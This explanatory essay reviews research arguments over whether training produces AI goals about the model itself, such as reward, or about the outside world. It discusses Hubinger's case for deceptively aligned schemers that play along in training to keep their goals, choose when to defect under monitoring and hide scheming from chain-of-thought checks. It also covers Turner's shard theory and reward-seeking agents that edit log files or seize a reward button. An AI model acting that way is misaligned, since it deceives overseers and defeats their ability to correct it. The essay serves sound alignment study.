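# Whether training more easily forms goals about the model itself or goals about the world

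## What a goal refers to, and what it costs a network to have one

Developers train an AI system by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure. They choose the measure but don't directly choose the network's goals, and many different goals can earn the same score. A trained network might come to pursue something about itself, such as its reward, the survival of its weights or its place in deployment. It might instead pursue something in the outside world, such as gold coins, human welfare or the carrying out of an instruction. AI safety researchers disagree about which kind of goal forms more easily in training. Much of the disagreement concerns inductive bias, a training method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that score equally well.

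*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects among motives, works through the case of an agent that writes software. On each training task the agent's reward is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that stands in for human judgement of the output. The tests and the reward model together form the grader. Here are some goals that would lead the agent to score well:

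- It wants its code to be correct.
- It wants the user to approve of the code.
- It wants the grader to return a high score.
- It wants to stay deployed, and expects developers to keep a model that scores well.
- It wants to complete some project in the world decades from now, and passes tests today because a model that fails them will never get the chance.

On most tasks all five goals lead to much the same code, but in unusual cases they lead to different behavior. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that cares only about correct code scores lower than an agent that wants a high score. The same essay describes a subtler case, an agent that wants the reward number in the log files to be high. While its best option is to pass tests, training strengthens this goal as readily as a goal of getting reward. Once the agent can edit the log, the two goals lead to different actions, because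 editing the log does not increase the reward that training uses.

In the essay, saying that a model "wants" X, or is an X-seeker, means that it tends to choose actions it predicts will lead to X. This describes the model's behaviour without implying that the network contains a component corresponding to the goal. But arguments that compare what the weights must contain for the model to pursue one goal rather than another do assume something like such a component.

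### Two distinctions

A self-referential goal is about the model's own reward, weights, influence or situation, while a world-referential goal is about something outside the model and its training. This distinction is easily confused with another, which concerns how a goal picks out its object. A goal is indexical if it can be stated only with a word like "I", "my", "here" or "now", and both self-referential and world-referential goals can be indexical or non-indexical.

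| | Indexical | Not indexical |
|---|---|---|
| About the model or its training | "My score on this task is high" | "Scores are high, whoever earns them"; "The model named M-4 stays deployed" (where M-4 happens to be this model) |
| About the outside world | "The user talking to me now gets working software" | "As many gold coins as possible exist" |

Copies give a practical test. Suppose two copies of the coding agent work on separate tasks and only one can have some extra computing time. If each wants "my score" to be high, they are rivals. If each wants scores to be high whoever earns them, they agree that the time should go to the copy that can use it best. (That second goal is a borderline member of its row: its object is reward in general, and the model's own reward is just one instance.)

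These distinctions should be kept separate because a difficulty may apply to one and not the other. If it is hard for a network to represent which model is "me", that makes it harder to have a goal about "my score", but not one about "scores, whoever earns them". The difficulty also applies, at least partly, to following instructions, because the model has to pick out the instruction that somebody gave to it. A further complication is that "my" can refer to the weights, the running copy, or the current task.

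### What reward does

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, the grader computes a reward, and an algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. For each weight, the algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering it would have made the better-scoring attempts more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely, then moves it a small step in that direction. Training consists of a very large number of these steps.

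In this procedure, reward is a number used to calculate the update, and the network need not receive it as input. The coding agent reads the task description, the files and whatever its tools return, and it could complete its training without ever reading its own score. Reward strengthens whichever computations led to the actions that scored well. If the agent has a concept of reward, the concept came from somewhere else, perhaps from text about machine learning that it read during pretraining (the earlier phase in which it learned to predict large amounts of text), from test files left in view, or by inference. So we can't tell whether the agent pursues reward just from the fact that reward shaped it.

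### Measures of cost

"Simple" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they do not rank goals in the same order.

The most theoretical measure is program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on some chosen universal computer. To apply this to a network, one imagines rewriting its algorithm in a language like Python and asks how long the code would be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of his report on scheming AIs, calls this "re-writing simplicity" and notes that the answer depends on the language. The usual reply is that any universal computer can imitate any other with a fixed-length prefix, so the choice matters only up to a constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, a critical review of the theory of prediction that rests on this measure, objects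 that the constant can matter. For any two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as the data grow without limit, but for a particular sequence, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes. This objection is important here because goals are particular, fixed items, and the differences in dispute may be a few dozen bits.

Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters, or weights, that a network uses to encode something. This measure doesn't require imagining the network's algorithm rewritten as a program. A simpler algorithm leaves more weights free for other tasks, which should raise reward. He finds this the most compelling reason to expect training to favour simplicity.

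In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) connects program length to weight size for looped transformers, networks that apply the same block of layers repeatedly, with weights of fixed precision. He proved that the smallest total weight size with which such a network can compute a function approaches K divided by the logarithm of K, up to a constant set by the precision, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function. This gives little help with comparing goals, because the result holds in the limit of very long programs and is far too coarse to detect a ten-bit difference between two goals inside a million-bit program. It also concerns the best possible network. Musat leaves open what training finds, and his partial results on randomly drawn weights suggest that a similar match does not hold there.

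The remaining measure is computation per decision. A schemer does well in training to gain power for some other, long-term goal, so before it acts it has to reason from that goal to "pass these tests." An agent that just wants a high score can skip that step. A kludge, a collection of narrow drives that each switch on in some contexts and together earn high reward, can skip nearly all such reasoning. *The behavioral selection model* lists this as a possible advantage of kludges, but notes that a single general goal may need fewer parameters to cover every context. A goal that does best on one measure can therefore do poorly on another, and nobody has established how to weigh the measures against each other.

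### Complexity given a world model

To do its job, a capable network already needs a world model, the part of its knowledge that represents how things are and what actions lead to. The coding agent's world model will contain tests, users, money and probably reward, whatever the agent turns out to pursue. A goal can reuse one of these concepts, and the only addition it needs is a pointer, which is whatever makes the concept serve as a goal without storing it a second time. The network therefore doesn't need to add all the extra complexity of "human welfare" to pursue it, even though it is a far more complicated idea than "gold coins".

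The relevant quantity is therefore conditional complexity, K(goal | world model), the extra information needed to specify the goal once the world model is given. A standard identity, exact up to a small correction, shows why the rest drops out:

K(world model and goal) ≈ K(world model) + K(goal | world model)

If two candidate agents share a world model, the first term is the same for both, so only the second can favour one over the other. Carlsmith uses this argument, following Hubinger and colleagues. Musat reports that Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland propose a similar approach to induction in general, which prefers programs that are short given all the information already available.

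An analysis by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, which Carlsmith discusses, adds up the complexity of the world model, the procedure that searches for good actions, and the goal. The first two cancel when candidates are compared only if the candidates differ just in their goals, which the analysis assumes. Carlsmith doubts this assumption because an agent that must reason about when to play along with training and when to defect may need machinery that a plain code-writer lacks, and that machinery also takes parameters.

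Converting bits into odds requires an assumption about how training selects goals. Suppose that among goals that score equally well, training arrives at each with probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is now the conditional complexity. Each extra bit then halves a goal's chances, so a goal that needs ten more bits than another is 2^10 = 1,024 times less likely, and one that needs twenty more is about a million times less likely. On this assumption, even small differences in complexity would be decisive between two individual goals.

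These calculations have two limitations. First, probability may fall more slowly with complexity than 2^(−K). If it falls as 2^(−K/2), a ten-bit difference changes the probability by a factor of 32 rather than 1,024. Second, the calculations concern single goals, but people want predictions about kinds of goal. Under 2^(−K), a kind containing one ten-bit goal is as likely as a kind containing 1,024 twenty-bit goals. Carlsmith does not assume that probability is proportional to 2^(−K).

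### The evidence that networks prefer simple functions

The theoretical support usually cited is the Levin bound. Draw a network's weights at random, and let P(f) be the probability that the resulting network computes the function f. Then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + O(1))

where O(1) is a constant that does not depend on f. This is a ceiling: complicated functions must be rare, but nothing guarantees that any given simple function is common. Carlsmith suspects that it is close to empty. Once we fix a distribution over weights, we can always give short code names to the likely functions, so the likely functions count as simple by construction, whatever the distribution was. He adds that Mingard, who has defended the result, regards it as non-trivial, and that experiments with an independent measure of simplicity seem to him more substantive.

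Those experiments began with small networks that map seven binary inputs to one binary output. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) found that every function that random weights produced with high probability had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, meaning roughly that a standard compression method could greatly shrink its table of outputs. This result could not show that the bias towards simple functions caused good learning, because nobody had a way to reduce the bias.

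In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (final version 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues weakened networks' preference for simple functions by using a certain activation function and widening the spread of the initial weights. The networks learned functions of seven binary inputs. Seven inputs give 128 possible patterns, so each function is a table of 128 zeros and ones, and there are about 3 × 10^38 such tables. The researchers trained each network on 64 of the patterns and tested it on the other 64. Around 2 × 10^19 tables fit the training half perfectly, and picking among them at random does no better than chance on the test half. When the target function was simple, the ordinary network did much better than chance, and the network with the weakened preference did significantly worse than the ordinary one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

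The weakened network still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but this was not enough to keep the far more numerous complex functions from dominating. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the probability of each must fall about as fast as 2^(−K) to offset their number. In the ordinary network the two effects roughly cancelled, leaving total probability spread almost evenly across levels of complexity. If this result carries over to goals, the bias favours the single simplest goal much less heavily than the phrase "simplicity bias" suggests.

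Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern on small sets of 1,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 photographs. Here too, weakening the bias made the networks generalise worse.

### Does the route matter?

All this concerns networks with randomly drawn weights, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. If gradient descent reaches each solution about as often as random draws would, then the chance of reaching a solution depends only on its share of the space of weights, not on the path training takes. Mingard and colleagues found approximate agreement between the two in their seven-input system. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, caution that the general argument for such agreement rests on strong assumptions, such as networks of infinite width. Using small image classifiers with two-valued weights and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images,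 they estimated how well typical weight settings that fit the training set generalise. Gradient methods generally generalised better than random sampling, but the advantage generally shrank as the data grew. This is some support for ignoring the path of training when data is plentiful, though the networks tested had at most about 150,000 weights.

Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on the order in which it learned things. This order clearly matters in some cases, and a function with a short description can still be hard to learn. For example, gradient descent struggles to learn the parity function, which reports whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1, even though a single line of code computes it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) explains in its survey of the subject that parity does not break down into simpler partial patterns, so there is no partly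 correct version to learn along the way.

The coding agent faces a similar problem. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without adopting ways of cheating that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. Suppose the agent acquires a drive to make tests pass before it has any useful concept of reward. If that drive already earns nearly the maximum reward, there is little pressure to replace it later, however simple the new goal would be. With high path dependence, the relevant K is conditional on the world model the agent had when the goal formed, which may be much poorer than its final one.

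### From simple functions to simple goals

Suppose that networks do prefer simple functions. It still takes several more steps to conclude that they prefer simple goals.

The experiments measured the simplicity of tables of outputs. A goal is at most one of the things that produce those outputs, along with a world model and some way of choosing actions. "Win at chess" is a short goal, but a table of winning moves would be enormous and would hardly compress. Some of the measured simplicity also has no obvious counterpart among the goals of a coding agent. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) describes a bias towards functions that give nearly the same answer to every input.

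The starting point also differs, because an agent's reinforcement learning begins from a pretrained network that already has concepts and habits. The behavior of current language models still depends heavily on pretraining, even after reinforcement learning. Mingard and colleagues suggest that recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases of the optimiser beyond the simplicity bias present at the start. Transformers, the architecture behind these models, do show a simplicity bias, but the evidence again comes from Boolean functions of only a few bits. *Sometimes less is more* cites a 2026 finding that the bias on such functions is extreme enough for researchers to construct noisy data sets from which transformers fail to learn.

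Carlsmith raises what seems to me-free of any technicality the deepest difficulty.

His point is that facts and goals differ. A preference for simple hypotheses helps a network predict the world because the world's patterns tend to be simple, and this may be part of why gradient descent works. But unless some form of moral realism holds, there is no true goal that a simpler guess would be more likely to match. If training favours simple goals, it would have to do so as a side effect, much as a person might prefer a simple morality while believing that there are no moral facts.

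The remaining mechanism, freed parameters, applies to goals as it does to anything else a network stores. Its strength depends on how many parameters one goal would save over another, and Carlsmith thinks the number is very small.

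## The view that an arbitrary long-term goal about the world is cheapest

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argued that gradient descent will by default produce schemers. He thinks the advantage of a simple goal could be large, because the alternatives become harder for training to form as developers train for more complicated things. The schemer he has in mind has a long-term goal about something arbitrary in the outside world, such as gold coins or paperclips. It tries to score well and keep its goal intact only as a means to that goal. So on his view, a model could focus on its own training without having a goal about itself.

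Hubinger describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin in a video game but always put the coin at the edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right. Developers can correct this mistake by moving the coin. Hubinger's argument assumes that they keep making such corrections until a model can score well only if it fully understands what they want. By then, models with very different goals would behave identically throughout training, and inductive bias would determine which one the developers get.

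### Three models with perfect scores

Hubinger compares three kinds of model that could reach this point. He borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, about people who all follow the Bible faithfully but for different reasons.

An *internally aligned* model's goal contains the full training objective. Hubinger's example is Jesus, who does what God wants because he shares God's values.

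A *corrigibly aligned* model has the goal of finding out what the objective is and carrying it out. This goal contains a pointer to the objective instead of a copy. Hubinger's example is Martin Luther, who studies the Bible to learn what he should do and would change his behaviour if he discovered that he had misread a passage.

The schemer, which Hubinger calls *deceptively aligned*, has some unrelated goal and follows the objective to achieve it. Hubinger's example is Blaise Pascal, who would rather be doing mathematics but strictly obeys the Bible to avoid going to hell.

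An internally aligned version of the coding agent would have a complete description of good software built into its goal. A corrigibly aligned version would want to do whatever its developers ask. A schemer might want as many gold coins as possible to exist in fifty years, and write good software in the meantime.

The comparison is mostly among goals about the outside world. None of these models has reward as its final goal, and Hubinger discusses reward as a goal only because an audience member asks about it.

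### If the order of learning matters

Hubinger argues the case under both high and low path dependence because the evidence is mixed. When researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the language model BERT on the same data, the resulting models sometimes generalised very differently, which suggests high path dependence. But some networks that learn arithmetic perform poorly for a long time and then settle on the exact algorithm, apparently regardless of what they did before. This suggests low path dependence. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but he expects schemers in both cases.

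In the high path dependence case, the model picks up proxies early in training, while it is still building its world model. Proxies are rough goals that correlate with reward, such as going right or approaching anything that looks like a coin. Improving the proxies and improving the world model both have diminishing returns, so gradient descent should make progress on both at once. To become internally aligned, the model would have to perfect its proxies before it understood that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely for a complex objective, especially since most of the early gains in performance seem to come from learning about the world. He makes an exception for simple objectives such as predicting text, which is his main reason for guessing that pretraining alone will not produce schemers.

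An earlier essay on the same argument, *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, explains why the final improvements to a proxy would be slow. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of the algorithm.) If the proxy already agrees with the objective in 99% of cases, only the remaining 1% creates any pressure to improve it.

At some point, the world model represents what earns reward more accurately than the proxies do. The coding agent's world model might include the fact that users want readable code while its proxies still favor passing tests. Hubinger calls this gap an overhang. Any change that lets the model act on the information in its world model would raise its score, and he considers two such changes.

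Gradient descent could replace the proxies with a pointer to the objective, which would make the model corrigibly aligned. But the pointer has to pick out exactly what the developers want, and it might instead pick out whatever a certain computer has stored, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever the head of the company says. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees to be its mother. This usually works, but a duckling that first sees a human will follow the human. Learning more about ducks won't change that, because the duckling cares about the first thing it saw. Every such error lowers the model's reward until training corrects it, and the corrections slow down as the errors become rarer. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* gives the example of a model that should protect swans but has a pointer to white swans, an error that training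 can't correct until a black swan turns up.

Alternatively, gradient descent could keep the proxy and lengthen its horizon. A model that wanted coins in the current episode (one attempt at a task) would now want coins at all future times. If it understands training, it can use the planning ability it already has to work out that it will get more coins in the long run by scoring well for now and avoiding changes to its goal. It will also immediately act on everything it knows about the objective. A scheming duckling that found out which animal its trainers wanted it to follow would follow that animal at once. After this, training would do little to change the goal from whatever the proxy happened to be, because a model that wanted stamps would score just as well.

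Hubinger adds that lengthening the horizon is about equally hard whatever the training objective is, while the pointer gets harder to build as the objective gets more complex. So even if training tends to overwrite old goals, he expects it to eventually favor schemers as objectives become more complex.

All this depends on the claim that lengthening the horizon is a small change. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* offers some support for this claim by pointing out that "care about apples" is a simpler goal than "care about apples in this episode but not in others". The restriction to *this* episode is indexical, and removing it leaves a goal that doesn't refer to the model's own situation.

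RobertKirk, then a PhD student at University College London working on reinforcement learning, objected that the change may be harder than it looks. A long-term goal is of no use to a model until it can plan over the long term. Some proxies also have a built-in time limit. For example, a drive to wrap up a task and present it to the human makes sense only near the end of an episode. He suggested that a model might become aligned earlier in training, since alignment takes less planning ability than scheming. His objection seems strongest if the early proxies are a kludge of hundreds of narrow drives. An agent like that has no single time horizon to lengthen, and many of its drives, such as one to close brackets, would not lead to long-term plans no matter how long they lasted.

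RobertKirk also doubts that the overhang would appear. He argues that if the model's goals use the same concepts as its world model, then a better concept of a coin automatically gives it a better goal. He thinks the world model would learn to represent the objective mainly because the representation was useful as a goal. This seems wrong for language models, which learn concepts of instructions and helpfulness from predicting text, before reinforcement learning begins. But that order gives Hubinger's argument little support either, because if a good concept of the objective is available from the start, gradient descent can begin building a pointer to it before any other proxy is established.

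### If only the finished model matters

Now suppose that path dependence is low, so that training reaches much the same simple model by any route. Hubinger here uses the sum whose assumptions Carlsmith questions, with C as the length of code needed to write each part down:

C(model) = C(world model) + C(optimisation procedure) + C(objective)

All three kinds of model need to understand the world and plan well, so on his assumptions only the last term separates them.

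| Kind of model | What the objective term must specify | Its cost as training objectives get more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The whole training objective | Grows |
| Corrigibly aligned | The simplest pointer that picks out the objective in every training case | Grows, from a lower starting point |
| Schemer | The simplest goal that extends over the long term | Stays fixed |

If these costs are right, the schemer wins once the training objective is complex enough, whatever the gap was to begin with.

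Hubinger also supports this conclusion by counting the ways to be each figure in his analogy. There is essentially one way to be Jesus, because the copy has to be exact. There are several ways to be Luther, who could point to any of several Bibles with the same text, and an enormous number of ways to be Pascal, who can have any long-term goal. The more ways there are to be a figure, the fewer bits it takes to find one of them. Critics deny that such counts are evidence about what training finds, but Hubinger regards counting the ways and comparing the simplest goals as two approximations to the same quantity.

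### Why he doubts that a model would want reward

An audience member suggested to Hubinger that a pointer to reward might be easier to get right than a pointer to the developers' wishes. Reward is by definition what training increases, so a model that wanted it would score well without a copy of the objective or a long-term goal. Hubinger said this was possible, but thought a model was unlikely to literally care about the reward signal.

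One of his reasons is that "the reward signal" could mean either the value of a mathematical function or the number stored in certain transistors. He thinks either is usually complex to specify within the model's picture of its environment. The simplest pointer would pick out something the model already has a concept of, which is more likely to be a human than the reward signal.

This is plausible for an agent that learns a video game from scratch, because the reward function lies outside everything it sees, but much less plausible for a language model. Hubinger says in the same session that language models know "tons of facts about training processes", since they have to predict papers on machine learning. Carlsmith likewise supposes that a sophisticated model will already represent "reward on the episode". Ambiguity is also not specific to reward, since Hubinger's own list of wrong pointers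 shows that "what the developers want" is ambiguous too. A model that has the concept of reward may still have trouble working out which reward is its own.

Hubinger's other reason is that developers can test for the mistake. They can change the bits in the computer while keeping the human's instructions the same, then check whether the model follows the bits or the instructions.

I think this test rules out less than it appears to, and the coding agent shows why.

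Suppose the developers alter the number in the agent's log file, then reward the agent for following the user's instruction. An agent that wants a high number in the log may fail to follow the instruction, but one that wants the reward that training actually uses will follow it to get that reward. Any correction the developers make has to work through reward, so it cannot penalise a well-informed model for wanting reward itself.

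### Whether the schemer needs a pointer too

A schemer needs a specification of the training objective somewhere in its world model, and a way to refer to it, so that it can plan to do well in training. RobertKirk argued that this undermines the comparison of how complex schemers' and aligned models' goals are. If only schemers have these, their world models are more complex than those of other models. If every model has them, an aligned model's goal can also refer to the objective, and should be about as simple as the schemer's.

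Hubinger replies that the schemer's weights need to specify only its own goal, such as gold coins over the long term. While running, the schemer reasons that it should score well, works out what this requires, and holds the answer in its activations, the temporary values that a network computes for each input. A corrigibly aligned model has to store the pointer in its weights, because the pointer makes it care about the objective.

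RobertKirk replied that working out the objective afresh for every decision takes a lot of computation, so it might be more efficient for the schemer to store it. He added that an aligned model could also work out the details of its objective while it runs, storing only the goal "do what the training process incentivises". He thought this goal was about as simple as any arbitrary goal a schemer might have.

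But a model that wants to do what training incentivises for its own sake is hard to distinguish from a reward-seeker. It would follow the developers' wishes only where training rewards them. So if RobertKirk's objection succeeds, the alternative to scheming that training easily forms may be a goal about the model's own training. How hard it is to train a model to pursue what people actually want is a separate question.

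After a conversation with Hubinger, RobertKirk came to agree with him, but by his account only for the case where path dependence is low and simplicity is the only consideration. The argument also assumes an extremely small world model, perhaps just a model of physics, with everything else worked out while the network runs. Such a network stores no concept of a developer or a training objective that a short pointer could pick out. An aligned model would therefore have to store the whole objective, while a schemer could store one very simple goal and work out on its own that deception and power are useful.

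Language models store a vast number of facts and concepts in their weights, including, as Hubinger says, facts about training. They don't derive people and software from physics each time they read a sentence, and they couldn't with the limited computation they have for each word. For networks like these, RobertKirk's original objection still seems right.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a world model contains a million concepts and that pointing to any of them takes the same number of bits. Since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20, a pointer to "gold coins" takes about 20 bits, and so does a pointer to "what training rewards". So the schemer, whose goal takes a fixed number of bits to specify, no longer has an advantage over a model that uses a pointer.

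The argument from counting still holds, however. If half a million of those concepts could serve as a schemer's goal and only one could serve as an aligned goal, then schemers as a group are half a million times as likely, assuming that a goal's probability is proportional to 2^(−K). This gives schemers an advantage of about 19 bits, even though no individual schemer is simpler than the aligned model. The bits needed to specify a long horizon and any extra machinery for scheming would reduce that advantage. Pointers may also differ in length, and a coding agent that thinks about what its task requires thousands of times a day might well need a shorter pointer to that concept than to paperclips. Still, in a network with a rich world model, Hubinger's case for low path dependence depends mostly on the number of possible schemer goals.

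### The cost of extra reasoning

Hubinger raises one objection to his own view. A schemer that wants coins has to work out that writing good code will help it get them before it writes any. If training favours models that do less computation, this extra reasoning counts against schemers.

He replies that a strong preference for speed would make models worse. Developers build bigger models because extra computation lets a network use a simpler algorithm, and he thinks simpler algorithms generalise better because the real world's patterns are simple. As evidence, he shows results from an experiment that varied the size of the internal representation in language models trained to translate. The smallest models that could fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data. He therefore predicts that developers who want models that generalise will move away from favouring speed.

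These results are only indirect evidence about scheming. Shrinking a network's internal representation removes parameters as well as computation, and comparing whole networks of different sizes doesn't show whether training would eliminate a few unnecessary steps of reasoning inside a large one. One reader of *How likely is deceptive alignment?* also pointed out that computation is always limited, so even among models that generalise well, the faster ones can do more with the same amount.

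Carlsmith tries to compare the computation used in deciding to play along with the parameters saved by having a simpler goal. He imagines a network that can perform fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and supposes that deciding to play along takes at least ten of them, or about 0.1% of the computation. He also assumes that representing or pointing to a concept like honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. The loss of computation is then a thousand times larger as a proportion of the total, and he guesses that the saving in parameters would not outweigh it.

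Carlsmith calls this calculation hazy, and it could easily overstate the burden of a schemer's extra reasoning. A network might do that reasoning in parallel with its other work, or remember its decision to play along instead of making it again each time. If it stores the decision, however, that takes up parameters, and training might then discard the long-term goal behind it. A schemer also has to check whether it is time to stop playing along, which Carlsmith expects to be harder when developers are monitoring the model closely and setting traps for it.

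Hubinger also considers training that rewards a model for using little computation on average. He thinks chain-of-thought reasoning might encourage this, since a model can write a short chain for an easy problem. He guesses that such a model would skip scheming on easy inputs, where it is an unnecessary extra step, but might still scheme on hard inputs that require complex reasoning anyway.

### How large is the difference?

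Hubinger doesn't claim to know how strongly training favours schemers. He describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning that they would need that many bits of extra selection to get a different kind of model. If the number is ten, he thinks a fairly modest technique, such as combining several models, might be enough. If it is 10,000, they may have to fundamentally change how they train models. He guesses that training against any scheming visible in a model's chain of thought would gain about two bits, because a model that hides its scheming is only slightly more complicated than one that shows it.

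When a reader asked for probabilities, he gave some off the top of his head and warned against taking them too seriously. He put the chance of schemers among the models at about 80% if reinforcement learning in complex environments is the first route to transformative AI, and at about 30% if the first route is GPT-style language modelling.

He also says that dividing systems into three clean types is a simplification and "almost certainly false" of real systems. He thinks humans seem to be a mixture of the three, and he expects trained networks to be mixtures too. His analysis would then apply to how much of each kind of goal a network has.

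## The view that training builds drives toward whatever was present when reward came

Hubinger starts from the rough proxies that a network picks up early in training and asks what will replace them. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks such drives will usually last. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he based this on how reward strengthens the computations behind an action. An agent that earns reward by putting trash in a bin was probably representing trash and bins at the time, so training should give it drives about them. Reward strengthens a concept of reward only if that concept was active and helped choose the action.

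Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably rather get reward without finishing the task than finish the task without reward. He expected intelligent agents to have some desire for reward, but a weaker one, because drives about other things would form first.

### A coin on the left or the right

A very small agent shows how this works. It stands in a room with a coin on one side and can step left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for stepping toward the coin and 0 for stepping away. Its network computes two features: c, which is +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and b, which is 1 if the wall is blue. In this room the wall is always blue. The network gives each feature a weight and turns the sum into a probability:

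P(right) = σ(w_c × c + w_b × b)

Here the function σ converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Both weights start at 0, so at first the agent steps at random.

Turner's essay mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if they led to high reward. In the simplest version, the change to a weight is the product of a learning rate (say 0.1), the reward, and the slope of the log-probability of the chosen step with respect to that weight. The slope is (1 − P(right)) × feature for a step to the right, and −P(right) × feature for a step to the left. Suppose the agent happens to find the coin twice:

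| Coin and step | Reward | Change in coin weight | Change in wall weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Both left | 1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The coin weight has risen to 0.10, and the wall weight is back at 0. After many more episodes, the agent heads for the coin wherever it is, and the wall's color makes almost no difference.

The network could also have a feature r, which represents the side where reward is available. If nothing in the network computes r, its value is 0 in every episode, so its weight never changes. Gradient descent can also build new features by adjusting earlier layers, but the signal that would build r has to pass back through r's own weight, so none arrives if that weight is also 0. Turner revised his essay in November 2022 because the original version had described reward as only strengthening computations that already exist. He still thinks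 training extends existing concepts more easily than it creates new ones. For example, someone who already runs away from wolves can easily learn to run away from large furry animals in general.

But if the network does compute r, the agent ends up with both drives. In this room the reward is always where the coin is, so r equals c in every episode, and r's weight grows by exactly as much as c's. Nothing in the agent's training distinguishes the two drives. The mechanism Turner describes therefore favors coins over reward only if the network, when it chooses what to do, represents coins and represents reward more weakly or not at all.

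### Why selection for reward doesn't settle the matter

Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even though it selects for agents that get it, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a coin, and the coin is the only yellow object in the room, then training also selects for reaching coins and for reaching yellow objects. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness without producing humans who mainly want to spread their genes.

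This reply shows that "the agent wants reward" doesn't follow from "training selects for reward", but it doesn't show which of the correlated goals will form. It is also weaker when training covers many kinds of task, because fewer things then accompany reward in all of them. Turner notes that if an agent both solves mazes and writes sonnets, both tasks could reinforce its thoughts about reward, while only mazes reinforce a drive specific to mazes. He adds that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

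Another argument for reward-seeking relies on proofs that certain learning algorithms converge to the behavior with the highest reward. If seizing control of the reward button yields the most reward, such an algorithm will eventually produce an agent that seizes it. Turner points out that these proofs require far more exploration than any real agent could do, since a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He thinks that by the time the agent understands the button, it will have other goals and a reason not to press it. An agent that cares about coins can predict that pressing the button would make it care about pressing buttons instead, and so collect fewer coins.

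People who avoid heroin because they don't want to become addicts seem to reason this way. However, a commenter on one of Turner's later essays suspects that people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad strategy for getting reward. The human evidence is mixed. Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry.

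The choice of algorithm matters too. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some agents predict the reward of each available action and pick the action with the highest, so they have the feature r by design. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches over possible actions in this way, would maximize reward. He suspects that the important question for real systems is how much of their computation goes into such a search when they choose an action.

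### Many drives instead of one

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory, which holds that an agent's values consist of many "shards", influences on its decisions that become active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time the person comes to value the friendship.

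David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue by accident. The sugar triggers reward, which strengthens whatever computations were recently active, including one for reaching toward bright red discs. If crying brings a lollipop within reach, the computation behind the crying is strengthened too, and the two can link up into a longer routine. Random twitches also gain some strength, but they don't keep gaining it because they don't reliably lead to sugar. The baby ends up with a drive toward every concept he can represent that helped him get reward. Udell adds that no drive can form around a concept the network doesn't represent.

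On this view, training naturally produces a kludge of drives toward whatever was present when reward came. The pressure to replace these drives fades quickly once they earn nearly all the available reward. For example, once the coin agent steps to the correct side 99% of the time, each success changes its weights by about 0.001, a fiftieth of the original amount. A reward feature that appears only at this point can gain very little from the coin task.

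A kludge also becomes easier to sustain when the developers use few kinds of reward function. The coding agent may see a million different tasks, but if test cases and one reward model score all of them, it might get by with one drive to make tests pass and another to write things that the reward model likes. It would also need some way of balancing them when they conflict. What adds to the number of drives it needs is a new way of grading, more than a new task. If each task came with its own unusual scoring rule, the agent would need either a great many drives or a general tendency to work out what the grader wants. (Some researchers think this gives a general drive toward reward the advantage.)

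A kludge might not last in a more capable agent. Udell expects that drives capable of planning will outmaneuver those that aren't, and will keep the agent out of situations that would strengthen competing drives. He compares this to a student who turns down a place at a prestigious law school because she doesn't want to become more egotistical. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant wonders whether shard theory describes only the stage before the planning drives take over.

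The coding agent has less opportunity for this than the student, though, because its developers choose which tasks it trains on. A drive can influence what happens during a task, but it can't easily keep the agent away from tasks that strengthen other drives.

### Wheaton's argument about the order of learning

In Hubinger's account of scheming under high path dependence, a proxy goal must form before the model understands what its developers want. David Wheaton argues that language models gain this understanding before a proxy goal forms. He puts the chance that schemers will emerge by default in transformative AI at less than 1%.

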